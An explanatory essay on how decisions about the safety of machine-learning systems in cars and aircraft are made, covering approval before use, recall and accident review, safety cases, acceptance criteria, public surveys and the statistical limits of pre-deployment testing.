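# Who decides whether a machine-learning system is safe enough: approval before use and review after accidents

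## The decision and who can make it

Machine learning makes software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Cars, aircraft and hospital scanners now carry software made this way, and some of its failures can kill people. Somebody therefore has to decide whether a system is safe enough to use, and somebody has to be able to withdraw it. In some fields, an authority decides beforehand using *pre-deployment criteria*, the conditions a system must meet before anyone may use it. In others, the official judgement begins only after harm has occurred, which is called *accident-triggered review*. Most arrangements combine the two.

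Many people get a say in whether a system is safe enough. Suppose a car company trains a neural network to brake when a person is in the car's path. A neural network is software whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match the examples. The engineers test it on recordings kept out of the training, then on a track with dummies, and it passes. The company's head of safety could still refuse to release it, but approves the release.

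If the country licenses such systems, an official now examines the evidence and can refuse approval. Under *self-certification*, the maker declares that its own car meets the rules and can sell it without an official's agreement. A taxi firm then buys two hundred of the cars. It could have declined or insisted on trying ten first, and its insurer could have refused cover.

Seven months later, on a wet evening, a road worker crosses a closed lane carrying a sheet of reflective plastic. The network scores the scene as empty road. The taxi driver brakes by hand, misses the worker and files a report. An event like this, which injures nobody but shows how an accident could happen, is called a *precursor*. The taxi firm could respond by parking its fleet, and the car company could switch the feature off, but both leave the report in a queue. A month later, another of the cars hits a worker carrying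 a similar load and injures her badly. Police impound the car. The road-safety regulator demands the car company's data and could press for a *recall*, the formal correction or withdrawal of a product already in use, which for software is often just an update. Before the regulator does so, the company remotely disables the feature in every car it has sold. A year later, an accident investigator publishes the cause, with recommendations that nobody is obliged to follow, and a court decides what the company owes the worker.

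### Why a learned system is hard to check

Braking for pedestrians is a *safety-critical application*, a use in which a failure can kill or seriously injure people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a wider engineering definition that also includes significant damage to property or the environment. Both definitions classify the use rather than the network, so the same network would not need approval to sort holiday photographs.

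Reviewers of ordinary software compare the program with a specification, a written statement of what it should do. This works well for part of the braking task. Engineers can write "brake if the gap divided by the closing speed falls below 1.5 seconds", and anyone can check the code against that sentence for every possible gap and speed. But nobody can write an equivalent sentence for deciding that a patch of pixels is a person. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian is. Engineers turn to machine learning largely because they have no complete answer. The training data then take the place of a detailed description of safe behaviour, and *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) lists this among the new problems in showing that such a system is safe.

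Training examples are a poor substitute for a specification. A specification covers cases that nobody has thought to list, while a training set is finite and may not represent real road conditions. Salay and Czarnecki point out that even a representative set may contain few dangerous moments, because they are rare, and that traffic can drift away from the data over the years. ISO 26262, a prominent safety standard for car electronics, recommends a long list of methods for verifying and testing software. By their weighted count, about half of those methods no longer apply when there is no specification. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the network's internals, nearly all the testing methods still apply, but about three quarters of the verification methods, such as reading through the code, do not. The count is from 2018 and covers one standard, so the exact fractions matter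 less than the general pattern that developers are left to rely mostly on testing.

Developers must still write requirements. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) acknowledges that loose requirements are part of the appeal of machine learning, but still calls for concrete ones wherever a rare event could hurt someone. A tester can check a requirement such as "detect a standing adult at 40 metres in rain", even if "adult" has no definition outside the data.

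A learned system can also cause harm even when nothing is broken. In the imagined crash, the camera, computer and brakes all worked as built. Older safety standards mainly cover malfunctions. ISO 21448, a newer standard for road vehicles, covers functions that are inadequate for the situation, including the case of the reflective sheet.

The braking network is a *learned system*, meaning that engineers fitted its behaviour to data and then fixed it before use. A *learning system* keeps changing its behaviour from data while in use, so it may no longer behave as it did when it was approved. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes the same distinction in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. Learned systems also change when the maker retrains them and releases a new version, and someone must then decide whether the old approval still holds. One way medical regulators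 handle this is to authorise a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists future changes to a medical AI device and the tests for them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a harder case in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A company may build its product on another firm's model, and if that firm alters the model without notice, the company cannot freeze the version it assessed.

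### The people who can say no

Powers vary by country and industry, but the usual pattern is this:

| Decider | Before use | Once the system is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Withholds or releases it | Updates it, disables it or starts a recall |
| Operator (airline, hospital, taxi fleet) | Declines to buy it, or limits where staff may use it | Switches it off |
| Licensing authority | Refuses approval or attaches conditions | Suspends or withdraws approval |
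| Market regulator | Writes standards, without approving each product | Investigates, and may require a recall |
| Accident investigator | Usually has no role | Finds causes and recommends changes |
| Court | May hear a challenge to a rule or an approval | Awards damages, enforces or overturns orders |
| Insurer | Refuses cover or sets its price | Raises the price or ends cover |
| Legislature | Decides who holds the other powers | Changes the law |

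The developer knows the most about the system and can usually act fastest, but it has the most to lose from a delay. Regulators try to keep responsibility with the developer. The FAA roadmap warns against treating an AI system as the pilot's colleague, because that blurs the responsibility of the system's designer and maintainer, who answer for it unless the law assigns that duty to someone else.

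A market regulator can have a strong power that it rarely uses. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) may set vehicle standards and require recalls, but it says that manufacturers start many recalls voluntarily, while others follow its investigations or come through the courts. In April 2026 the agency ordered a recall of certain air-bag inflators, twelve of which had ruptured. The law firm Sidley described this as NHTSA's first defect recall order in decades. The power probably works mainly as a threat, since a manufacturer that expects an order has reason to recall first.

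Accident investigators are in nearly the opposite position, with great authority over the facts and almost none over the product. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and selected road crashes. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) states that it has no power to regulate equipment or start enforcement action, though the agency credits its recommendations with many safety features now standard in aircraft and cars. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, the board issued 131 recommendations in 2025 and follows each one until it can close the file, which usually takes several years. That year it closed files with 67 recipients whose response it found acceptable and with 9 whose response it did not, and in those nine cases it could do little more than record its disapproval.

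Insurers and courts influence safety decisions through money. An insurer cannot forbid a product, but where the law requires insurance, a fleet that no one will insure cannot legally operate. A court generally acts only after someone brings a claim.

### Setting the criterion, judging the system, stopping it

The question "who regulates this?" includes at least three separate questions: who sets the *acceptance criterion* (the level of risk at or below which a system counts as safe enough), who judges whether a particular system meets it, and who may stop the system.

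The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* separates setting the safety criterion from judging whether a vehicle meets it. The transport minister drafts a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The first statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it, and until then the minister cannot authorise any vehicle. The minister also decides whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and the authorisation must specify the locations and circumstances in which it can. Engineers call such limits the *operational design domain*, meaning the conditions (roads, weather, speeds or, in medicine, patients) for which a system's makers designed it and in which the authorities permit it.

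Several people can stop a vehicle. The minister can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, breaches a requirement or fails the test in any one of the locations or circumstances it covers. The minister can also suspend an authorisation temporarily on suspicion alone, but must intend to investigate, and the suspension must end after the investigation unless the suspicion is confirmed. The company can appeal. Once the minister has made the necessary regulations, police officers and vehicle examiners will be able to seize an individual vehicle that they reasonably suspect of endangering the public. Where nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must watch for problems during the journey and respond to them. Much of this is not yet in force. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full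 implementation in the second half of 2027.

Setting a safety standard, judging whether a system meets it, and stopping its use should be kept separate because they call for different evidence. A constable dealing with a driverless car stalled across a junction doesn't need to know whether it drives better than a careful human. The NTSB can reach a well-supported view of why a system failed without stopping its use. Under self-certification, the authority sets the standard and keeps some power to stop the product, but the maker judges whether the product meets the standard.

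### Between before and after

Approval before use and review after an accident are two ends of a range, ordered by how much harm has to happen before anyone examines the system. In *staged release*, which is close to the approval end, permission widens step by step as evidence from supervised use accumulates. The imagined taxi firm might have started with ten cars on dry roads, then added rain, then darkness, then the other 190 cars. Each step requires a new decision before the wider use begins, based on evidence that only earlier use can supply.

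*Post-market monitoring* is the collection of performance and incident data after a product goes on sale. British law links it to the original decision by having the minister apply the same self-driving test at first authorisation and throughout the authorisation period, according to the official notes to the Act, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024). A vehicle that passed in 2028 could therefore fail in 2030 even if it had not hit anyone.

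Reviews can also cover precursors, events that warn of a possible accident. Aviation relies heavily on these, with airlines and authorities searching operating data for them and trying to reduce the risk before an accident happens. The inspectors created by the UK Act may investigate an incident that only had the potential to cause damage, and their purpose is to find causes rather than assign blame. All of this depends on someone reporting the event. When Congress considered a draft of the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a US bill on automated cars, Michael Brooks (2026) of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected that it would limit reporting to crashes. Regulators would then not learn about disengagements (moments when the automated system hands over or gives up control) and other events that might have warned them. In the imagined case, nobody outside the two companies would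 have recorded the first reflective sheet.

What people learn from an accident often becomes a criterion that later systems must meet. In July 2026 the US government was responding to mishaps by developing new requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The next manufacturer will have to meet those requirements before its vehicles are used.

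### What a safety case contains

In many industries, whoever decides whether a system is safe enough reviews a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases entered formal use in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

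Lee and colleagues describe the usual three parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is material, such as test results, that establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that carries a reader from the evidence to the claim. For the braking network, one strand might run:

- Claim: on city streets, at up to 50 km/h, the system fails to brake for fewer than 1 in 10,000 people in its path.
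- Argument: the test encounters resemble those on city streets, so the failure rate in the tests is a fair guide to the failure rate in traffic.
- Evidence: 30,000 recorded encounters, none of them used in training, with no failures.

The claim here can be false even if the evidence is accurate. In the imagined crash, the middle line failed because no recording showed a person behind reflective plastic. A reviewer who checked only the test results would have approved this case, but asking where the 30,000 encounters came from might have revealed the problem.

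A full safety case has many such parts. For a car, Salay and Czarnecki include the hazards, the safety goals that address them, the chain of requirements leading from those goals to the software, the test and verification results, and an argument that the list of hazards is complete enough. A learned component makes the last step in the chain of requirements harder, because the requirements must lead to a trained network instead of ordinary software.

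Feakins and colleagues insist that engineers should begin the safety case with the design and keep revising it until the product goes out of use. They attribute the safety of aircraft to decisions engineers made throughout development, and treat a test flight without a crash as only one piece of the evidence. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that someone assembles at the end to justify a release already decided on.

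An outside reader gives some protection against that. Lee and colleagues propose that developers build the safety case, that a government body or an accredited third party check it, and that a registry store the checked version so that auditors can trace later changes. Under a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving, manufacturers would also provide a case made of claims, arguments and evidence, which the authorities would examine during type approval, according to the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on its safety principles. The US Congress bill, as introduced in February 2026, has a weaker check. Manufacturers would have to complete a safety case before selling an automated car, including the acceptance criteria they themselves had used. The regulator could prescribe what a case must contain, but would receive one only on request. At an earlier hearing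 covered by Smart Cities Dive, Brooks called the draft bill's safety-case provisions "problematic" because they did not require companies to submit their cases routinely to anyone.

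## How safe is safe enough: acceptance criteria and public opinion

The claim in the safety case for the imagined braking network was that it would fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. Tests can help show whether the network meets that figure, but not whether the figure is good enough. Whoever picks the figure is deciding how many people the system is allowed to hurt. Acceptance criteria take six main forms, and a system can pass under one and fail under another.

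### The main forms of criterion

An *absolute rate* sets a ceiling on how often a harm may happen, regardless of how safe the alternative is. The best-known one is in the US design rule for large airliners, section 25.1309 (reprinted by CustomsMobile), which requires every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and forbids any that results from a single failure. The FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an extremely improbable condition as one that nobody expects to occur during the operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. Engineers translate this as no more than about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. A thousand airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulate 90 million hours, so at that rate there is about a 9% chance that any of them suffers the failure.

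Regulators derived the figure from accident records, starting from roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed about a tenth of these accidents to aircraft systems, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, which leaves one in a billion for each. The ceiling therefore applies to each kind of failure separately, and it depends partly on the assumed round number of a hundred. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the guidance that accompanies the rule, covers how to calculate the average probability per flight hour.

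British safety law often requires a risk to be *as low as reasonably practicable*. The maker must keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a regulator values preventing a death at £2 million. If adding a second camera across a fleet would cost £2 million and prevent two deaths, the maker must add it. The maker can leave out a laser scanner that would cost £50 million and prevent one more death. If scanners become cheap, the same car may no longer be acceptable, even though it is as safe as before.

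A third criterion requires a new system to be *at least as safe as the one it replaces*. If a hospital's current readers miss 8 cancers in every 100, software that replaces them may miss no more than 8. This criterion is easy to explain, but the standard it sets is only as high as the old system's level of safety.

*Positive risk balance* is a stricter criterion, which requires automated cars to cause less harm overall than human drivers do. If human drivers kill 5 people per billion kilometres, automated cars that kill 4.9 pass. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made deployment conditional on a criterion of this kind in 2017. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) point out in *How safe is safe enough?* that how much safer the cars should be is still an open question.

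Those human drivers include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The UK standard of the *careful and competent* driver excludes them. The Department for Transport describes this as the legal benchmark for human driving too. If careful drivers kill 3 people per billion kilometres, a car that kills 4 over the same distance has a positive risk balance but falls short of the UK standard. The Act's section on the *Statement of safety principles* (2024) would permit a stricter standard, but the UK government's draft statement of June 2026 does not set one.

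The draft contains no death rates. The government argues that trials in Britain are too small to give statistically significant results, that crash statistics become available only after authorisation, and that some police forces' records are unreliable. Assessors would instead look for behaviour such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, using the demanding standard of a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. The UK government expects cars that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as careful drivers. This may not be true of a learned system, as in the imagined crash with the reflective sheet.

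The last criterion is the *absence of unreasonable risk*, which makers would have to demonstrate under the draft UN regulation on automated driving. Car-safety standards define an unreasonable risk roughly as one that society would find morally unacceptable in the circumstances. Suppose a car causes half as many deaths as human drivers but fails to stop for 1 in 50 children who step out from behind a bus, and a month's work would fix the fault. An assessor could call that risk unreasonable despite the good average. The UN draft would also require the car to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, so a maker could have to meet both criteria.

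### One fleet, several verdicts

Suppose that people in one country drive 10 billion kilometres a year and that automated cars could take over all of that driving. The cars still have the fault with reflective sheets. The invented figures below are deaths per year.

| People killed | All human drivers | Careful and competent drivers only | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 38 | 23 | 16 |
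| Pedestrians and cyclists | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Road workers | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 34 |

The automated cars have a positive risk balance, with 34 deaths compared with 50. They are also at least as safe as what they replace when everyone is counted together, but they are six times as dangerous for road workers. Judged by deaths alone, they are slightly less safe than careful and competent drivers. They would probably also breach a principle in the UK draft that makers should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users.

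If £5 million of extra training data would remove the fault, the risk is not as low as reasonably practicable, because the 12 deaths a year, valued at £2 million each, come to £24 million. An assessor looking for unreasonable risk would probably object too. The cars also fall far short of aviation's figure. At an average of 40 km/h, they take 250 million hours to drive 10 billion kilometres, so this fault alone kills 48 people per billion hours. Careful human drivers, who kill 120 people per billion hours in all, would also fail aviation's test by a wide margin.

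Choosing between the criteria means deciding whether saving 26 lives among other road users can justify 10 more deaths among road workers, who may never have agreed to share a road with these cars.

### How much safer people say the cars should be

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) studied what risks the public would accept. They surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin in China, a convenience sample according to Insurance Journal (2018). About half judged risks from human-driven cars, and the rest judged the same risks from self-driving cars, so nobody had to say how many times safer a self-driving car should be. A typical scenario was one road death a year for every 10,000 people. Respondents could answer that they would never accept this risk, found it hard to accept, found it easy to accept or fully accepted it.

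Acceptance fell along a regular curve as deaths became more frequent, so the researchers could estimate the death rate that, say, half of each group would accept, and divide one group's rate by the other's. By this measure, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* and got an average ratio of 5.5 for deaths, compared with 4.7 in China. The ratios for injuries were lower, at 4.0 and 2.4 respectively.

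Shariff and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of 1,745 Americans how safe a ride-sharing service would have to be before they would ride with it. Respondents answered with the percentage of the average driver's accidents that the car would have to avoid. Half were asked about a self-driving car and half about a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. At 75% and 90% safer, people were significantly less willing to ride with the machine than with an equally safe human.

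Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a British survey that used the legal standard, a competent and careful driver, as its reference point. In December 2024, the consultancy DG Cities asked a representative sample of 1,000 people whether they would use an automated vehicle at various levels of safety. 3.7% would use one that was slightly less safe than such a driver, 36.8% one that was as safe, 56.5% one that was slightly safer, and about three in four one that was much safer. The jump between "slightly less safe" and "as safe" suggests that people treat the human level as a minimum. But the survey did not put a number on "much safer", so it cannot confirm the four-to-five-fold figure.

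Answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. In a second DG Cities survey, in February 2025, support for introducing automated vehicles widely almost doubled if they would reduce deaths and serious injuries by 10% rather than leave them unchanged. TransportXtra reports a similar DG Cities result, in which a 5% reduction lifted support from under half to nearly three-quarters. Yet a 10% improvement persuaded hardly any of the Americans to take a ride. The countries and years differ, but so do the decisions, since a person can favour allowing a technology that they would not yet use.

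### Why the demands are high, and how far to believe them

People may want very safe cars because they think they drive very safely themselves. In the first American survey, the median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Respondents couldn't use that scale to say they were worse than average, so Shariff and colleagues asked another 896 people to rank themselves among US drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. Only half of drivers can be in the safer half, so many of these people must be wrong. Those who rated themselves highly also tended to demand a safer car.

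Some of this demand is reasonable, however. If nine drivers have one crash each in a decade and a tenth has eleven, the average is two, and nine of the ten really are safer than average. Switching to a car of average safety would make each of those nine more likely to crash.

Shariff and colleagues also tested whether people would demand less safety if they were less overconfident about their own driving. In May 2018 they surveyed 1,925 online workers and told about half of them that most people overrate themselves as drivers. The group that was told this placed themselves at about the 61st percentile, compared with the 73rd for the rest, and demanded less safety from a human driver. Their demands for a self-driving car were not significantly lower. Overconfidence therefore seems to be a weaker cause of those demands than the correlation in the earlier surveys suggests.

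People may accept less risk from a machine than from a person largely because they trust it less. Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a ride with either a taxi driver or a self-driving car, both as safe as the average human driver. The students were less willing to accept the risk of the self-driving car, and their lower trust in it explained the difference better than fear or dread did. Most were 25 or under and few had driven much, so the result may not apply to experienced drivers.

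The risk people say they accept can also be far below the risk they live with. Half of the Chinese respondents accepted at most about 2 deaths per million people a year from human-driven cars. The World Health Organization's estimate of the real rate was about 90 times higher. In South Korea the real rate was about 8 times the stated limit. A regulator who enforced these limits would have to take ordinary cars off the road. Liu and colleagues explain the gap by saying that people put up with the risk for the benefits, which their survey did not ask respondents to weigh.

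Many people also underestimate the harm that occurs with human drivers. In the DG Cities survey of December 2024, 92% of respondents guessed too low when asked how many people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, and the official figure was 29,711. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) criticises research in this field for constantly asking how risky automated cars seem but rarely asking the same about human drivers. It also cites a finding that pedestrians and cyclists view automated cars more favourably than drivers do. A survey about riding in or buying these cars misses much of what matters to pedestrians.

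Attitudes may also change with experience. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who relax soon after getting into a driverless car, and then perhaps trust it too much. They accept that their respondents' real behaviour could differ substantially from their answers, since hardly any of them had ridden in one.

### Whom people trust to decide

In *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman (2023) treats who decides, and on what data, as the leading ethical issue in deployment. TransportXtra reports that in DG Cities' research, more than half of the UK public wanted an independent regulator or government body to oversee the safety of automated vehicles, while 30% trusted manufacturers to assess themselves.

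The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) explored the reasons in six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Participants thought government should set the standard, and they distrusted information from manufacturers, which they saw as having a commercial interest in rapid deployment. Asked afterwards which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world safety outcomes. The sample was small and unrepresentative. DG Cities also helped run the workshops, so the findings are not fully independent support for DG Cities' own survey.

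The share of workshop participants who called the careful and competent standard a reasonable benchmark rose from 37.9% beforehand to 72.6% afterwards. The change partly reflects how the organisers explained the standard, with a diagram that placed careful and competent driving well above average as a "golden standard". Before they saw the diagram, most of the participants who drove thought that the majority of UK drivers were already careful and competent, while none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. The researchers recommended defining the benchmark as the standard of only the very best drivers. The government's draft uses a comparison with drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, which could include a great many ordinary people, so some of the 72.6% may have endorsed a stricter rule than the one in the draft.

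Aviation professionals also want an authority in charge. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports a survey by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, with 231 valid responses by January 2024. Respondents rated their comfort with, trust in and acceptance of eight imagined uses of AI from 1 to 7, and the overall average was 4.4. Software that assigns airlines to terminals scored highest, at 4.88. A system that takes over air traffic controllers' work and leaves them out of practice if it fails scored lowest. Of the respondents, 171 (74%) rejected at least one of the eight uses.

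Respondents were much surer about regulation. The survey asked about it for six of the uses, and Waller's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* reports that between 80.5% and 98.3% were in favour, depending on the use. Between 51.8% and 76.5% wanted EASA to provide the oversight. EASA ran the survey and circulated it partly among its own AI community, which probably raised that share. The survey measured feelings about particular uses and did not ask how low a failure rate should be. Only 6% of the reasons respondents gave for rejecting a use concerned a threat to aviation safety, whereas 28% concerned effects on the people working with the system.

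### Public demands or expected lives saved

A regulator who wanted to save the most lives would probably allow automated cars once they were somewhat safer than the average driver. Modelling by the research organisation RAND, which Shariff and colleagues cite, supports early release, partly because developers need experience from cars in use to improve them. On this view, a regulator who waits for the level of safety the public prefers leaves people exposed to less safe human drivers.

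Public preferences can lead to more harm overall. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of being ineffective over one with a 1% chance of being ineffective and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. In a population of 10,000, that choice leaves 100 more people unprotected to spare one person an injury. If people react the same way to driverless cars, they might reject them over a few deaths of an unfamiliar kind while tolerating many of a familiar kind.

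One argument for heeding public opinion is that a safer car saves nobody if people refuse to use it. Liu and colleagues warn that crashes under a lenient rule could provoke an overreaction and deter people from using self-driving cars. Polls by the American Automobile Association, which Shariff and colleagues cite, offer some evidence of this. The share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, around the time of widely reported deaths involving Uber and Tesla vehicles. Such a quick change is also a reason not to base a permanent standard on any one poll.

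High demands can also be a sensible response to weak evidence. Confirming a small safety advantage takes an enormous amount of driving, so a car that its maker calls 10% safer than the average driver could actually be more dangerous. Requiring a car to be four times as safe leaves room for the maker to be wrong. People may also care about things that a count of deaths omits, such as who dies and whether they had any say. *Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US* analyses what 6,750 people wrote in their own words about the technology. They mentioned safety concerns more often than safety hopes, and many questioned the developers' picture of how the cars would fit in with other road users. The researchers therefore challenge the usual approach to public engagement, which is to educate people.

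Regulators can resolve part of the conflict by allowing a slightly safer car and letting passengers decide whether it is safe enough for them to ride in. Pedestrians and road workers have no such choice, so their objections to bearing extra risk deserve more weight than a potential passenger's reluctance to ride. Surveys are a poor guide to how much safer the car should be, because a 5% improvement gets majority support under one question and a fourfold improvement seems necessary under another. They show more consistently that people do not want makers to judge their own products.

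Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, consulted on three safety standards for self-driving cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who is never at fault in an accident, or safer overall than the average driver. All respondents agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to adopt, so the commissions recommended leaving the choice to the minister. The 2026 draft rejects any standard stricter than that of a careful and competent driver, partly because a higher one would delay the expected safety benefits.

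## What testing can prove before use

In the safety case for the imagined braking network, 30,000 test encounters without a failure supported the claim that the network fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000. Supporting a claim of a lower failure rate takes more failure-free tests, which limits what testing can prove before a system goes into use. Testing can support a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000, but mostly not the much lower rates that matter for deaths on the road or in the air.

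### The rule of three

Suppose the network has the same chance *p* of failing at every encounter, and that one encounter has no effect on the next. It gets through one encounter with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of 30,000 successes in a row is about 5%, and for a worse network it is smaller. So if a network gets through 30,000 encounters without failing, either its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 or the testers had luck that occurs at most one time in twenty. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

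The general rule comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, and a tester who wants to support a bound of *b* needs about 3/*b* failure-free trials. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, a single failure during the test raises the 3 to about 4.7.

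The 95% describes the test, so it is not the probability that the network is safe enough. That probability also depends on how good the network was likely to be before anyone tested it.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without killing anyone. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Showing that a system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours requires 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. A thousand airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years.

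Showing that a system is better than the benchmark takes much more testing than showing that it is no worse. Suppose self-driving cars kill 20% fewer people per mile than human drivers. In just over 11 billion miles, human drivers would kill about 124 people and the cars about 99. Chance alone moves a count of that size by about ten in either direction, so a gap of 25 is just large enough to detect. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a test of this length has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, while a test of 5 billion miles has only a 50% chance. If the cars are 5% safer, the required distance rises to 215 billion miles, and the cars would kill more than 2,000 people during the test. The benchmark would also change over that time, as it did between 1994 and 2013, when the American death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles.

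### The older argument about software

Well before self-driving cars were sold, software engineers had concluded that testing could not practically confirm very low failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

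Programs get more reliable as engineers fix their bugs, so an early trend might predict the final failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this kind of extrapolation on experimental data from a program whose chance of failing on each input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. Even if the trend continued perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

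In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures early, leaving those that rarely cause failures and are hard to find. In one command-and-control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new bug that is worse than the old one, and ruling that out by testing requires running the software for a long time again.

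They also calculated that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system should, after *t* hours without a failure, give it a 50% chance of running another *t* hours without one. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give even odds on the next thousand, and provide almost no evidence about the next billion. Strong confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the developer's track record. But if a method has succeeded in all ten projects that used it, the same kind of calculation gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding in the next, which is far too low for a flight computer.

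Both papers argue that nobody can demonstrate extreme software reliability in advance, though they don't deny that some software achieves it. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but accepts that this is unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought their basic message still held. They also objected to readers who had attributed a fixed numerical limit to them. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can afford.

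The usual aviation guidance works around this problem by deliberately not assigning failure probabilities to software, according to Pai (2025) in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. It instead requires developers to follow a rigorous process for finding and correcting errors. That process depends heavily on comparing the program with a specification, which a learned system lacks.

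### What learned systems add

Pai points out that a fixed machine-learning model that gets a particular input wrong will get it wrong every time. Its failure probability is the probability that it will receive one of those inputs, which depends on where the model is used as much as on the model itself.

A network's failure rate can depend heavily on where it is used. Suppose the imagined network misses half of all people carrying reflective sheets and 1 in 50,000 of everyone else. In an ordinary city, where 1 person in 100,000 carries such a sheet, it fails in about 1 in 40,000 encounters, well within the claimed rate of 1 in 10,000. Beside a large building site, where 1 person in 1,000 carries one, the unchanged network fails in about 1 in 1,900 encounters and no longer meets the claim.

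The test would probably have missed the problem, because there is about a 74% chance that none of 30,000 people encountered in the ordinary city is carrying a reflective sheet. The 3/*n* bound would still be correct for that city, but it bounds an average, and a rare scene barely affects an average until it becomes common. Conditions can also change while the vehicle stays in the same city, for example when a supplier introduces shinier sheeting or the city starts a decade of roadworks.

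Retraining a network, for example to recognise reflective sheets, changes many of its internal numbers at once, and it may then fail in some scenes it used to handle. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn that a forecast based on a long run of improvements would miss an update that made the system much worse until the next failure occurred. Strictly, the count of failure-free miles restarts at zero with each version, unless someone can justify carrying part of it over.

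### Whether benchmarks can give assurance

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that no test set can give regulators the assurance they need about deep learning (machine learning with large, many-layered neural networks). They say that safety tests for other products rely on a causal theory that connects the test with future use. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, Newton's laws imply that it will also do so at 30 km/h, because the forces are smaller. Nobody has a comparable theory of neural networks, so a network's success on one input does not imply success on a similar one.

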